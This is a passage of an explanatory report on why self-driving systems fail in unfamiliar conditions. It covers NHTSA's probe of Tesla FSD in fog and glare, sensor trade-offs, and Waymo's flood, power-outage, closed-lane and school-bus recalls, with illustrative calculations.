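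The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes are evidence of a fault in the warnings, but much weaker evidence of how often FSD crashes in poor visibility, because the count leaves out the many foggy or sunlit trips that ended safely.

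Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability on an earnings call in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage. The name suggests that the network uses the camera's raw measurements of light. Ordinary cameras lose some detail when they compress the range of brightness before storing an image, so using the raw measurements could plausibly help with a low sun. It could not recover light that fog or dust had blocked from reaching the lens.

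If a person could still have made out the vehicle ahead in the images, these crashes involved distribution shift; otherwise, they involved a sensing failure. In both cases the system also failed to give an alert, and the software that should have given it may itself have had too few training examples.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that could settle this. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, the agency asks for the size of the training sets behind two versions of Tesla's visibility monitor and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in each, figures that outside investigators seldom see. It also asks for the monitor's counts of correct and false alarms, its thresholds, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking. Among other things, the agency wants to know how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view and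 how long after that it alerts the driver.

According to the letter, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla may have done this because there were too many false alarms, since a loud warning that is usually wrong irritates drivers. But making the alert quieter also makes it easier for drivers to miss a correct warning. The agency has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety.

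Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a recall or of the case closing. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. It usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would end in about September 2027.

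### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

One request in the July letter is for the emails, tests and reports behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss. However, the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence for that conclusion.

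Tesla defends using cameras alone partly by appealing to human eyesight and low cost. In messages to Electrek's editor, Elon Musk also argued that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars are now widely available, and says that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk against removing radar in 2021.

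An extra sensor could do harm because the software has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. Suppose that in clear weather the camera software misses 1 per cent of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 0.1 per cent of empty scenes, while radar misses 5 per cent and reports an obstacle in 2 per cent of empty scenes. In fog, the camera software misses 60 per cent of obstacles and radar still misses 5 per cent. If the errors are independent, simple rules for braking give these results.

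| Brake when | Missed, clear weather | False alarms, clear weather | Missed, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera detects an obstacle | 1% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Both detect it | 5.95% | 0.002% | 62% |
| Either detects it | 0.05% | 2.1% | 3% |

These invented figures partly support Musk's argument. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, as Tesla's automatic braking did at the time of the Culver City crash, misses more obstacles than it would with the camera alone. Braking when either sensor detects one produces 21 times as many false alarms. In fog, however, adding radar helps a great deal, but only if the car is allowed to brake on radar alone.

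The obvious compromise is to rely more on radar when the camera images are poor, but the system again has to detect when they are. Radar can help with this too. If it is tracking a moving car forty metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty lane, something is probably wrong with the camera's view. A camera-only system has no such independent check and has to judge the quality of an image from the image itself. Comparison with radar might have triggered an earlier warning in the further crashes described in Tesla's responses, in which FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead.

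Glare affects lidar less than it affects cameras, but lidar handles fog and dust less well than radar does, because they scatter laser light. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly all other companies working on driverless cars use both radar and lidar alongside cameras. Their choice does not prove that Tesla is wrong, since none of them has published a comparison of the same car with and without the extra sensors. But now that better radars exist, the case for using radar to check the cameras seems stronger than the case against it.

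### Handing over to the driver

Tesla's other safeguard is the driver, who is supposed to watch the road whether or not an alert appears. In practice, this safeguard is weakest when the software fails suddenly.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, the driver takes $t_r$ seconds to react and the car then brakes at a rate $a$. To avoid a collision, the warning has to come at least

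$$t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle. At 70 miles an hour, with firm braking of 7 m/s², the second term is 2.2 seconds. American road designers customarily allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and react. The warning is then needed 4.7 seconds ahead, when the obstacle is still 148 metres away. A driver who relies on an alert two seconds before impact will not have touched the brake when the car hits. The warning in Culver City came even later than that.

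Supervising drivers may well need longer than that. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, review research finding that people who supervise automation become bored and less alert when they have little to do. One study found that their attention did not necessarily recover after the system switched off. The inattentive drivers in the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes fit this pattern, and the Summon users who did not stop two cars with snow-covered cameras may fit it too.

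Bauchwitz and Cummings also tested whether the car would alert the driver when it needed help. In March 2020 they tested three Model 3s on a track in North Carolina, with a driver who pretended to be distracted. Each car drove on Autopilot at 25 miles an hour towards a simulated construction site, where a painted line shifted traffic to the left and seven traffic cones blocked the original lane. They expected every car to alert the driver at once, but in 14 of 30 trials (47 per cent) the car gave no alert.

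Two cars steered round the cones every time. The third did not steer round them in any of its ten trials, and in seven it gave the driver no warning. Three cars are too few to show how common this was, and Tesla has since replaced the software. The cars still had radar, so radar alone does not guarantee a warning.

Even when Autopilot alerted the driver, its warnings escalated slowly. If the driver ignored the usual request to hold the wheel, Autopilot waited about 10 seconds before giving a stronger warning and another 5 before the last one. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 470 metres in those 15 seconds. That timing may suit a driver whose hands have drifted off the wheel on an empty road, but it is too slow to help one approaching a stopped car in a dust cloud.

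Tesla's marketing also makes supervision harder. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to account for 15 public statements, including the company's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while FSD drove, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's vision was impaired, or even that they were responsible for stepping in. Such statements encourage the inattention that makes a late warning dangerous, although Tesla does state on its website that active supervision is required.

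Conditions that blind the cameras may also blind the driver. A person who takes over at 70 miles an hour in thick fog is already going faster than any careful driver would have chosen. A warning is most useful when visibility starts to fall, and the car itself could respond before anyone takes over.

For example, the car could limit its speed so it can always stop within the distance it can see. If that distance is 50 metres and braking is as firm as before, the limit is about 52 miles an hour for software that reacts in half a second, and about 32 for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds. The car would only have to estimate how far its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle, not whether the scene is out-of-distribution. That estimate can be wrong too, but a 10 per cent error changes the speed only slightly, whereas a car that relies on recognising unfamiliar scenes stays at full speed when it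 misses one.

The same approach suits a car with nobody to take over. The Cybercab also relies on cameras, though it is not among the models in EA26002. A driverless car has to slow down or stop by itself, or ask remote staff what to do. Stopping in a live lane in fog endangers the traffic behind.

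## Limits on where and when a system may drive

Another way to limit the harm is to keep a car out of fog, floods and other conditions it handles badly. These limits are part of the system's operational design domain (ODD), which typically covers road type, location, weather, speed range and lighting, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

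A scene can be inside the ODD but almost absent from the training data, as with the rare European road sign. Training data can also cover conditions outside the ODD. For example, a company may have thousands of hours of snow recordings and still forbid driving in snow because ice blocks the sensors.

Let $D$ be the set of permitted scenes. If a company enforces its limits perfectly, the car encounters only scenes in $D$, and $Q(x)$ becomes $Q(x \mid x \in D)$. This distribution can still differ from $P$, because an ODD usually specifies roads, weather and speeds but little about the objects on the road or how they move. Nothing suggests, for example, that the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix was outside Waymo's limits.

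### Limits in a manual and limits in software

For a private car, the limits may exist only in the owner's manual, as Smart Summon's did. Autopilot's road limits also existed only in the manual in March 2018, when a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The car entered the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp and hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 miles an hour. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, died.

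Tesla had told owners that Autopilot was for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. It advised against using the system on city streets, on sharp bends or in weather with poor visibility. But the software did not restrict drivers to suitable types of road, even though Level 2 systems could by then identify the kind of road they were on. Drivers could switch Autopilot on almost anywhere it detected lane markings.

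After the fatal Williston crash of 2016, in which a truck was crossing the highway at an ordinary junction, the NTSB had already asked Tesla and other makers of Level 2 systems to build in safeguards that restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for (Recommendation H-17-41). Five manufacturers replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla had sent no formal reply by February 2020, but it told investigators that such limits were "not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where to use them. It also said that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

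In March 2019, a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway, and a Tesla on Autopilot drove into it at 68 miles an hour. Neither the car nor the driver braked. More than 34 side roads and driveways joined the highway within the surrounding five miles, so it had cross-traffic. The NTSB concluded that further crashes were foreseeable unless Tesla enforced its limits. It had also asked NHTSA to verify that manufacturers enforced such limits, but NHTSA said it did not plan to check and would act if it found a defect.

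Tesla's position fits the definition of Level 2, in which the human is the driver, but it makes the limits advisory and relies on drivers' attention, which tends to lapse when they are supervising. The NTSB has the stronger argument, though a limit on road type would have achieved less than its report implies. Such a limit would have prevented Autopilot from running in Williston and Delray Beach, but not in Mountain View and Culver City, where the crashes happened on freeways.

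The relevant condition in Mountain View was clear lane markings, and the markings had faded. Software can look up the type of road on a map, but it has to judge how clear the markings are from camera images. Autopilot briefly lost its prediction of the lane line as it steered into the wedge, and it did not alert the driver. Enforcing such a limit is therefore as hard as detecting fog or glare.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

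In a driverless service, the company sets and enforces the limits. Waymo keeps its cars inside a mapped area and can withdraw them in bad weather. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood washed it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*), but nobody was hurt.

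Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, since it reduces spray and the risk of skidding. It does nothing about depth. Suppose a car weighs 2,300 kilograms and its underside measures about eight square metres. If no water leaks in, the car floats once the surface is

$$\frac{2{,}300}{1{,}000 \times 8} \approx 0.29\ \text{m}$$

above its underside, which means roughly half a metre of water on the road. The tyres lose much of their grip before that, and a current can then push the car sideways however slowly it entered. From the surface alone, neither a camera nor lidar can reliably measure how far down the road is.

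Waymo reported that its cars "may slow but not stop" for a potentially untraversable flooded lane on faster roads, and left the form's cause field blank. One plausible explanation is a compromise that suits ordinary wet roads. Most standing water is shallow, and a car that stops in a 40-mile-an-hour lane may be hit from behind, so slowing down is usually the better choice. The failure was covariate shift if the software learned that preference from data with few deep floods, or a wrong priority if engineers wrote it as a rule. In either case the car detected the water, so a better water detector would not have been enough.

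Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding is likely. This reduces the number of floods the cars meet, but the recall filing describes no change in how a car responds to one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

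Nine days after that letter, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush, and another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. According to Claims Journal (2026), Waymo said the street had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such alerts are only one of its inputs (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding from a burst water main, which no limit based on weather would cover.

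One passenger said that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Waymo later said that one vehicle in Atlanta had needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). These numbers are small for a severe storm, which suggests that most of the fleet avoided the water or coped with it. But the interim remedy had been in place for a month, and at least one car still drove into floodwater, as the San Antonio car had.

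No amended filing with a final remedy for the flood defect had been found by early December 2026, though Waymo was working on a remedy. S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software* reports that Waymo paused freeway driving to allow updates for flooded roads as well as construction zones. Waymo did file a remedy for the construction zones, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the new software had reached every driverless car by 29 June.

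### Safe stops and remote assistance

When a car can't resolve a situation within its operating limits, it can either stop safely or request remote assistance. Engineers call a safe stop reaching a minimal risk condition, and the car ideally stops at the side of the road, out of traffic. In remote assistance, the car sends a question and its camera views to an operations centre, where a member of staff replies with advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed. The car still steers and brakes itself.

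Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its staff do not watch the cars continuously and that the driving software may reject their advice. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way to a centre in the United States and 250 to one abroad. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is enough only if cars seldom need advice or staff can give it quickly.

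How often driving systems ask remote workers for help is unknown. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, and all of them refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla disclosed that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as well as advise it. All seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The case shows that the software can fail to catch a remote worker's mistake, though not how often this happens.

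The two fallbacks also depend on each other. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses its connection will often pull off the road and wait. As the report points out, this assumes the car can find a safe place without help, but it may have needed help because it could not make sense of the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built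 up, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a similar figure for the number of cars that stalled, but that figure probably counts stoppages, since one car can stop several times. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

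A simple model shows how a modest rise in questions can stop so many cars. Suppose a fleet has $N$ cars, a moving car asks for help once every $\tau$ minutes on average, and the staff can answer $c$ questions a minute. A car that is waiting for an answer asks nothing further. Once the staff are fully occupied, the number of moving cars settles at the level where they ask exactly $c$ questions a minute, so the number standing still is about

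$$N - c\,\tau.$$

In a hypothetical fleet of 600 cars, 20 staff who each need 30 seconds per answer can give $c = 40$ answers a minute. On a normal day each car asks once an hour, so the staff get 10 questions a minute and only about five cars are standing still at any moment. If the cars start asking six times as often, every 10 minutes, the formula gives $600 - 40 \times 10 = 200$ cars standing still, 40 times as many as on a normal day, each for about five minutes. If the jams also make the scenes harder to judge and each answer takes a minute, 400 cars stand still for 20 minutes each.

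These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published the data needed to check them. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates about other causes, such as a mobile network failure or cars rejecting the staff's advice. He also suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation but doesn't rule out the others. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order of the answers then matters, because a car at the back of a queue can't use its answer until the car in front has moved.

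Smith also raises an objection about what counts as a safe stop. He argues that if a Level 4 car pauses in a live lane to wait for a person, in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 may be the more accurate label. Having to count a stop in a junction as a failure would give a company a reason to make its cars clear the junction before asking for help.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. This seems right for the individual junction, where each car met a familiar scene that called for the usual response. But more cars than usual met such a scene at the same time, and the operations centre was unprepared for this. The software was designed to ask for confirmation, however, so the software and operational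 causes are hard to separate completely.

### Why a fleet fails together

Human drivers also struggled that day. The police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the dark signals. But human drivers do not all depend on one office for permission to continue. If 600 of them each had a 10 per cent chance of freezing at a dark junction, independently of one another, about 60 would freeze, and the number would nearly always lie between 45 and 75. If the same software drove 600 cars, and there was a 10 per cent chance that it couldn't handle a new kind of event they all met, the average would still be 60. But there would be a 90 per cent chance that no car froze and a 10 per cent chance that all 600 did.

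City traffic can flow round 60 stopped cars spread over many streets much more easily than round 600. Emergency services can also plan for a regular number of stranded drivers, whereas a fleet that rarely fails gives them little practice for when it does. In San Francisco, the shared software produced the same uncertainty in many cars, which then had to wait their turn for help from the same staff.

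Central control has advantages too. Waymo told its whole fleet to pull over and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, which no authority could do with thousands of private drivers. It can also change every car's behaviour at once. After the power cut, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it told the city that it had set up a system for ranking urgent problems. The outage information should shorten the queue considerably, but using it also removes some human checks, so the company has to be confident that the cars can judge dark junctions well enough on their own.

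### Moving to a new city or country

A company that expands its ODD chooses to face a distribution shift, so it can prepare. Companies commonly start with a small ODD and enlarge it. When Waymo opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on 24 February 2026, it limited service to zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). It invited its first riders in batches, as Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) describes.

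A small zone lets the company map every street and drive it many times, but it doesn't shorten the list of things the weather can do there. The San Antonio flood came eight weeks after the public opening. If a city has one severe flood a year on average, at a random time, the chance that eight weeks of driving will include one is

$$1 - e^{-8/52} \approx 14\%.$$

Even a full year of driving in a city that averages one severe flood a year gives only a 63 per cent chance of encountering one. A company that operates in ten such cities should expect about ten severe floods a year, so its fleet will encounter them regularly even though they are rare in each city. Some of what the company learns in one city will help in the others, since deep water is much the same everywhere, but it has to learn in each city which underpasses flood first.

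Crossing a border adds concept shift, because the traffic rules change as well as the surroundings. Waymo's plans for 2026 included London and Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left. The Singapore experiments suggest that a company can prepare for this by giving the model the local rules as an input, rather than relying on it to infer them from how the street looks.

Tesla ran into such rules when it introduced FSD in China in 2025. Elon Musk told investors that January that China did not allow the company to send its driving video abroad and that the American government did not allow it to train the system in China. Tesla relied on publicly available videos of Chinese streets and on simulation. Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties, because private cars may use them only at certain hours. A lane can be legal to use at one time and illegal an hour later, even though it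 looks the same. More video of the lane will not help a model that cannot read the sign, because the model also needs to know the posted hours and the current time.

Even a large amount of foreign driving data would have been of limited use here, because a car driven a billion miles in America would never have encountered a Chinese bus lane. Video from other countries can still teach a network what cars, cyclists and kerbs look like. Often only a small part of the necessary data is missing, but a company has to know which part.

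### What tight limits cost

The foggy city from the earlier example gives an idea of the trade-off. The model failed on 1.57 per cent of scenes there. Suppose the company forbids driving in fog and recognises 90 per cent of it in time. The cars then drive in all the clear scenes, which are 70 per cent of the total, and in a tenth of the foggy ones, which adds 3 per cent. With the same error rates as before, the failure rate is

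$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.1\% + 0.03 \times 5\%}{0.73} \approx 0.30\%.$$

The limit cuts the risk per scene by about four fifths and reduces service by 27 per cent. Two thirds of the remaining failures happen in fog that the company did not recognise, as happened with the water in Atlanta.

These limits can greatly reduce service. After the Atlanta storm, Waymo halted rides in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the suspension in San Antonio was the longest in the company's history. Passengers who can't get a robotaxi in a storm may drive themselves, and human drivers also enter floodwater, so a limit that makes the fleet safer does not necessarily make the city safer by the same amount. The problem would grow if many people gave up their own cars. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley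 have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles, since a service that shuts down in dangerous weather is unavailable when a city may need to evacuate.

Limits also reduce what the company learns. In the foggy city, the fleet now records a tenth as much fog as before. If the company keeps its cars away from every flood, its software will be no better prepared for one that arrives without a warning, and the company will have little evidence for relaxing the limit. It can still gather some experience without putting passengers at risk. By mid-May, for example, Waymo's cars were back on the road in San Antonio but were not yet picking anyone up. Cars with human drivers can also record bad weather, although they will mostly record people avoiding deep water.

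To relax a limit, a company needs to show that the car behaves well in the conditions it used to avoid. If the car had a 1 per cent chance of driving into deep water at each encounter, it would get through 300 independent encounters without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A run of 300 correct decisions is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. A fleet that met one flood a week would need almost six years to meet 300. Engineers might run 300 trials in a few weeks on a test track with a lane they can flood to different depths, but they would need to vary the light, the current and the road enough for the trials to resemble real floods.

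## Whether repairing one failure prevents the next

Engineers usually repair a failure by changing the software until it handles the recorded scene correctly, then sending the new version to the fleet. The change may also prevent failures in similar scenes, or it may prevent only that one. Testing has a similar limit, since a car that passes 300 trials in a flooded test lane has shown only that it can handle floods like those on the track.

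Suppose a fleet encounters ten kinds of freeway closure, each a hundred times a month, and wrongly drives into 1 per cent of them. If $n_k$ is the number of encounters with kind $k$ and $q_k$ is the chance of failing at one, the expected number of failures a month is

$$\sum_k n_k q_k = 10 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 10.$$

A patch that fixes only the kind of closure in the recording leaves nine failures a month. A repair that generalises, cutting $q_k$ by 90 per cent for every kind, leaves one. The company can also get to one by using its maps to keep cars away from nine closures in ten, but the software remains just as likely to fail at a closure missing from the map. The general repair and the maps produce the same incident count, so to tell them apart, outsiders need to know how many closures the cars encountered as well as how many they entered.

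Waymo's recall filings for roadworks and school buses give dates for the failures and the repairs. In both cases, similar failures followed the repair.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The closures were planned, according to the recall filing NHTSA published. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

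On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active roadworks. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* that his car first tried to merge into other lanes. It then went through the cones and "sped up straight away", with a highway patrol car in pursuit.

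Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the zone, or both. That ranking can be reasonable, because an empty lane behind a row of cones may be the safest place to go if the car ahead stops suddenly. The ranking causes trouble if the software applies it to an ordinary queue or a slow merge, which would fit Slade's account.

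A closed lane is also difficult for safeguards that work well against solid obstacles. The cones stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them, and the lane behind them may be empty for hundreds of metres. An occupancy network would correctly mark that space as free. To stay out, the software has to infer from the row of cones that the lane is closed.

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The original NHTSA filing of 17 June stated only that a remedy would improve performance around construction zones. According to the 2 July version, the new software was better at recognising the zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also made changes to keep cars out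 of planned works and to let remote staff do more if a car got in anyway.

As described, the repair was broad, addressing both stated causes and adding a precaution for cases where recognition failed. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and four days later every driverless car had the new software. None of the 13 entries had caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

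### Eleven more in the autumn

Rivers reports from the filing for a new recall, 26E086, that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more did so on 9 November. Those last three entries came after Waymo made an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That wording suggests Waymo was trying to keep cars away from closures more than to change how they respond to them.

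The last three entries are probably the ones on US Route 101 near Burlingame that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later cited. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, which would put them before the update. The later date is more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places them in the previous week. If the later date is right, the update did not prevent another group of entries within three days.

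The June recall covered only the fifth-generation system, while the new one covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation. Wilkins reports that the autumn events involved both generations, so at least some of the cars had the system that Waymo repaired in June. An entry by a sixth-generation car would be weaker evidence against that repair, since Waymo had said in June that cars outside the recall could not drive on freeways without a driver. But it would show that Waymo had not fully applied the lesson to the newer system.

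The counts alone don't show how much the June software helped. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile fell by about 15% if the fleet drove the same distance on freeways in both periods, and by about 72% if it drove three times as far in the autumn. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Neither Rivers nor Wilkins mentions any entries between the end of June and October, so the repair may have worked through the summer until the closures, the routes or the software changed.

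In a related failure, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back everything behind them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo's June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the July filing, this improvement applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. It may not have applied on an open freeway.

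The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman said the latest entries had come after restrictions and corrective measures that followed the events of 18 May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). It filed the new recall on 19 November, while still working on the remedy.

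Waymo said the autumn freeway events caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It also called them "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports. The lack of collisions is somewhat reassuring, but it is hard to accept that the events were isolated when three cars drove into the same closure, as seven had apparently done on a single day in May.

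### A prediction that set off an old rule

The school-bus failures began with a software update. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but drove on before the signals ended.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the school bus's stop arm was still out.

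A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a car moves on when it estimates more than a 50 per cent chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. Beside a stopped school bus, the old prediction method puts that chance at 20 per cent and the new one puts it at 60. The rule has not changed, but it now makes the car move on beside the bus, which it did not do before. The new method may still be more accurate on average, for example because stopped public buses usually do pull out soon. Engineers who tested only the accuracy of the predictions would then approve the update.

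The dates support Waymo's explanation, because the release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September and the first known event followed on 22 September. School buses also return to the streets in August, so violations could have increased at about the same time without any change in the software. Replaying the events through the older software would be a stronger test.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating an increase in cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritised avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall on 2 December. The filing covered 3,067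 vehicles and listed 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### Violations after the repair

The Austin school district recorded further violations, including one on 1 December, two weeks after the repair had reached every car, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. By then the district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating at times when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

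Waymo cars were still driving in Austin at those times the following month. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a violation at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

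The November repair may have worked as intended here, because the car stayed stopped and nothing in the account suggests that it tried to clear the way for the bus. It broke the law because a person answered its request for help incorrectly. The incident still counts against the repaired system, since the software requested help with a clear legal signal in daylight and then acted on the wrong answer. Cars could still pass school buses illegally even if engineers completely removed the fault from the August update.

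On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but the agency has kept the total confidential.

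That majority is weak evidence that the repair failed, because the period after the repair was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the completed repair. If NHTSA's count covers the whole following year, it includes roughly 35 school weeks after the repair. If there were two violations a week before the repair and 0.6 a week afterwards, the totals would be 18 before and 21 after. Most of the violations would then have followed the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70 per cent. NHTSA's finding does show that violations continued, which gives the agency good reason to look for causes that Waymo's recall did not address.

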